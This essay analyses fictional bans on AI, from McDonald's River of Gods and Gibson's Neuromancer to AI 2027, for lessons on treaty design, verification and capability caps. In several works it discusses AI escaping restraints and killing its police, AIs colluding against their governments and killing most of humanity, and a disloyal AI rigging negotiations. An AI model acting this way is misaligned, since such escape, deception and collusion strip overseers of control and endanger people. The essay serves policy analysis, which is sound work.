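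Bharat refuses because of money. Ashok says that a quarter of its foreign exchange comes from licensing *Town and Country*, a soap opera that aeais generate entirely. Bharat also does not want to antagonise the United States, so it compromises by banning aeais above Level 2.8, licensing the rest and posting its own Krishna Cops at airports and railway stations. Similarly, a state that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could avoid trade restrictions by following the protocol's limits, but Bharat chooses the limit itself.

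If Awadh's limit really is 2.5, an aeai between the two limits is contraband in Delhi but can get a licence in Varanasi. Ashok's stock is mostly at 2.75, so his business depends on the gap between them. A real agreement would create the same opportunity if members capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP and a friendly state outside it adopted a cap of 10²⁵. Developers would move to that state, even though it could fairly say that it had a limit.

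Bharat may not apply even its own limit to every aeai. The dancer's husband in "The Djinn's Wife" is A.J. Rao, a diplomat who also stars in *Town and Country*. Vector says that Rao becomes an outlaw when Awadh bans aeais above 2.8, so he must be above that level and therefore above Bharat's limit too. Perhaps McDonald did not check one story against the other, but Bharat could plausibly have exempted the stars of *Town and Country* because the show is its largest export.

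### Smugglers and Krishna Cops

The Hamilton Acts cover existing aeais, so owners stand to lose property they acquired legally. Ashok hears of the ban well before it takes effect and uses the time to move his aeais to Bharat. Miotti's proposed 2023 ban on possessing models above its threshold would have affected owners in the same way.

He has surgeons on a ship outside territorial waters fit the narrator's skull with protein chips that only the most detailed scans can detect. Most of the surgeons' other secret work is for Western armed forces, so some governments on the American side may be buying the same kind of hidden technology. The narrator then travels repeatedly from Delhi to Varanasi, posing as a bride in search of a husband and carrying a different aeai each time.

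Bharat's police catch the careless smugglers, but the narrator compares the whole effort to trying "to hold back the Ganga with your fingers". At the airport, the police spot a nervous young man with a couple of Level 2.85 aeais loaded onto an ordinary hand-worn computer, while she walks through the same passport control with better equipment.

On the day Awadh votes, the Krishna Cops scan every passenger leaving the Delhi train. The narrator escapes through a drain under the platform, which one of the aeais she is carrying remembers from an architectural simulation of the station. Customs officers have never had to deal with contraband that helps its carrier escape, but inspectors enforcing an AI agreement might, if a state used a forbidden model to plan how to hide that model.

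The police later arrest Ashok, and one of their robots beheads his young agent in the street. A news channel presents the arrests as a gesture of friendship between Awadh and Bharat and cuts away before the killing. The peace and conflict website Irenees calls the Krishna Cops "encounter specialists", an Indian term for police officers known for shooting suspects. Arrests of this kind are an easy way for a government to look compliant. In *The Little Goddess*, Washington rewards Awadh for passing the law, but no American inspector appears to check how well it works.

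When Ashok prepares to flee, he has the aeais moved but leaves his processors behind under dust sheets, and the narrator thinks the Krishna Cops are welcome to them. This is the clearest contrast with present-day proposals, since most treaty drafts have inspectors watch the processors.

McDonald's characters could hardly use that approach, because their chips are small enough to hide in a skull and one set can run five aeais at once. Training today's leading models takes far more hardware, but if better methods kept reducing that amount, a real agreement would come closer to the situation McDonald describes. The courier is less realistic, since a real smuggler could send a copy of a model over the internet and keep the original.

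### A forbidden mind made of permitted parts

*River of Gods* is largely about Generation Three aeais that have taken refuge in Bharat's data-havens, where aeais can run out of reach of other countries' laws. These aeais are far beyond anything the law allows. They are more than twenty thousand times above the human baseline, according to Mark Teppo's review for Strange Horizons, and each consists of many connected parts that act together around the world.

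Vector explains that the soap opera *Town and Country* and all its players turn out to belong to one of them, a superintelligent aeai that uses them to try to understand how people make stories of their lives. By staying outside the Hamilton Acts to protect its entertainment industry, Bharat also protected this aeai.

This is the novel's most useful idea for anyone drafting a capability limit. Officials who grade aeais one at a time could license most of a soap opera's cast without noticing how capable the cast is as a group. Scher and colleagues address a similar problem in hardware by treating chips in different places as one cluster if they work on the same task. A capability limit would need an equivalent rule for AIs. For example, a test of a single agent from the swarm that alarmed Amodei in 2026 might not have revealed what the group would do.

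The enforcers also use powerful AI. According to FactorDaily, the Krishna Cop Mr Nandha catches rogue aeais with the help of stronger ones named after gods such as Ganesha and Kali. If they are stronger than the aeais he hunts, the state is using AI that it forbids everyone else to use. Governments negotiating a real cap would probably ask for a similar exemption for their security services. Their rivals would then have to trust that they used the exempt AI only for police work, which would defeat much of the purpose of inspections.

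The novel leaves open whether the ban is justified. Grant reads the hunted aeais as symbols of any group that suffers discrimination. Teppo thinks Mr Nandha fails to recognise something sacred in what he pursues. Novelists need characters, so they tend to show a ban through an AI that readers have come to know, and destroying it looks like persecution. Treaty drafts mostly cover systems that nobody has built yet. Sympathy for Rao is therefore little help in deciding whether states should forbid a training run, though it may help explain why some people would resist a rule requiring the deletion of models already in use.

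### Self-improvement, taboo and war

The next table adds three works by other writers and film-makers. The bans they imagine have quite different rules, and none uses a graded scale like McDonald's.

| Work | What is forbidden | Who enforces the ban | Who stays outside | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *River of Gods* and related stories | Aeais above a set level | Krishna Cops in each state | Bharat, in part | Forbidden aeais shelter in Bharat |
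| *Neuromancer* (1984) | AIs that make themselves smarter | The international Turing police | No state; a wealthy family evades the rules | An AI kills the police and breaks free |
| *Dune* (1965) | Machines that imitate the human mind | Religion and custom | The planet Ix, in part | Ix slowly brings back machines |
| *The Creator* (2023) | AI in general | The American military | New Asia | War |

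In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, people may own AIs, but the Turing police destroy any AI that begins to improve its own intelligence. Every AI also has a device attached that can destroy it. The rule resembles the ban on recursive self-improvement that Representative Casar now wants. It leaves ordinary AI alone, but it requires officials to notice the improvement very early.

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, the police who enforce limits on AI notice the danger too late. Agents arrest the hacker Case for helping an AI called Wintermute escape its restraints. Wintermute, which had arranged for Case's recruitment, kills the agents by turning nearby robots on them. It then merges with a second AI and becomes much more powerful. The agents were sensible to investigate the people around the AI, since they could not easily follow its thinking. But by the time they made an arrest, Wintermute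 could already hire people and take over machines. A device that can destroy an AI is useful only if somebody decides to use it before the AI has such abilities.

The ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* has no capability threshold. Thousands of years before the story begins, people rose up against these machines, and their religion has since forbidden anyone to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind. The ban has lasted because nearly everyone is horrified by such machines. Trained people called Mentats do the calculations that computers once did, so rulers can obey the ban without giving up much.

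A taboo is much easier to enforce than a system of inspections, and Scher hopes that criminalising AI research would create a stigma, which is a mild form of taboo. But diplomats cannot create a taboo by signing a treaty, and the one in Herbert's novels took a long war to establish. That taboo also erodes as rulers tolerate the machine-makers of Ix for the sake of their products. In Herbert's later novels, the Ixians build devices that can replace the human navigators of starships. Exceptions for useful products could weaken an AI agreement in the same way, especially if each one looked harmless when members approved it.

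In Gareth Edwards's film *The Creator*, the United States tries to impose its ban on AI on an outsider by force. It outlaws AI after blaming it for a nuclear explosion that destroys Los Angeles. New Asia, a bloc of countries where people and robots live together, does not ban it. The American military then hunts AI across New Asia, using a huge armed station in orbit. A robot character later says that human error caused the explosion.

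The draft by Scher and colleagues requires credible evidence before a state takes military action, and the film shows why that matters. A government may sincerely believe its evidence and still misunderstand what happened, and it will find the mistake hard to admit after going to war over it. The Americans in the film also offer New Asia nothing in return for giving up AI. They can attack its territory because New Asia seems to have no weapon that can reach the station, which the heroes eventually destroy from inside. The film therefore overstates how freely one side could use force in a dispute with a nuclear power.

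### Chips and inspectors in *AI 2027*

Some problems that drafters discuss today appeared in fiction decades ago. Gibson imagined an international AI police force in 1984. McDonald imagined graded levels of AI, states that shelter forbidden AI, and police who catch small offenders while the most dangerous systems survive. Neither gives much attention to the chips and computation needed to build an AI, or to inspectors who could stop a project before it finished. This is understandable, since researchers first described scaling laws for large language models in 2020. *The Creator* came out later but also leaves out data-centre inspections, probably because they would be less exciting to watch.

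*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story that draws on trends in computing power and on war games. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In late 2027, OpenBrain finds evidence that its newest model is working against it. The story then has two alternative endings. In one, the company races on, and in the other, it slows down and replaces the model with safer ones. The United States and China reach a deal in both endings.

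In the race ending, the two countries make the deal in 2029, when both already have superintelligence. They agree to gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that reveal tampering and can run only Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI. Both sides make the change at the same pace, so neither has to go first. But neither country's AI is loyal to its government, and the two AIs have designed the arrangement to serve themselves. In 2030, they kill most of humanity with biological weapons.

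In the slowdown ending, the United States and China reach their deal in 2028. Most of the world's chips are already in known places, and the two countries use mutual inspection to make sure the chips run only AIs that comply with the treaty. The American AI is loyal to its makers this time, but the Chinese AI is disloyal and offers to rig the negotiations in America's favour in return for resources in distant space. China's government later loses power, partly because its own AI undermines it.

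Unlike the drafts, these agreements specify which AI may run but don't limit how capable it may be. A deal made that late cannot prevent superintelligence, only divide control over it. In both endings, finding the chips is no longer the hard part. The governments fail, or succeed at a rival's expense, because they rely on AI advisers whose loyalty they cannot check.

*AI 2027* gives much better reasons for its events than a novel has to, but its detail can make it seem more probable than it is. Each added event makes the whole story less likely. If a story depended on five steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The specific deals in *AI 2027* are therefore much less likely than the general possibility that the two governments will negotiate late and with the help of AI.

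Governments that reached a deal earlier than in the race ending of AI 2027 could write the terms themselves, before they depended on AI advisers more capable than any human negotiator. But they would have to accept cruder inspections, because the scenario's tamper-evident chips come from a world in which superintelligent AI already does the engineering.
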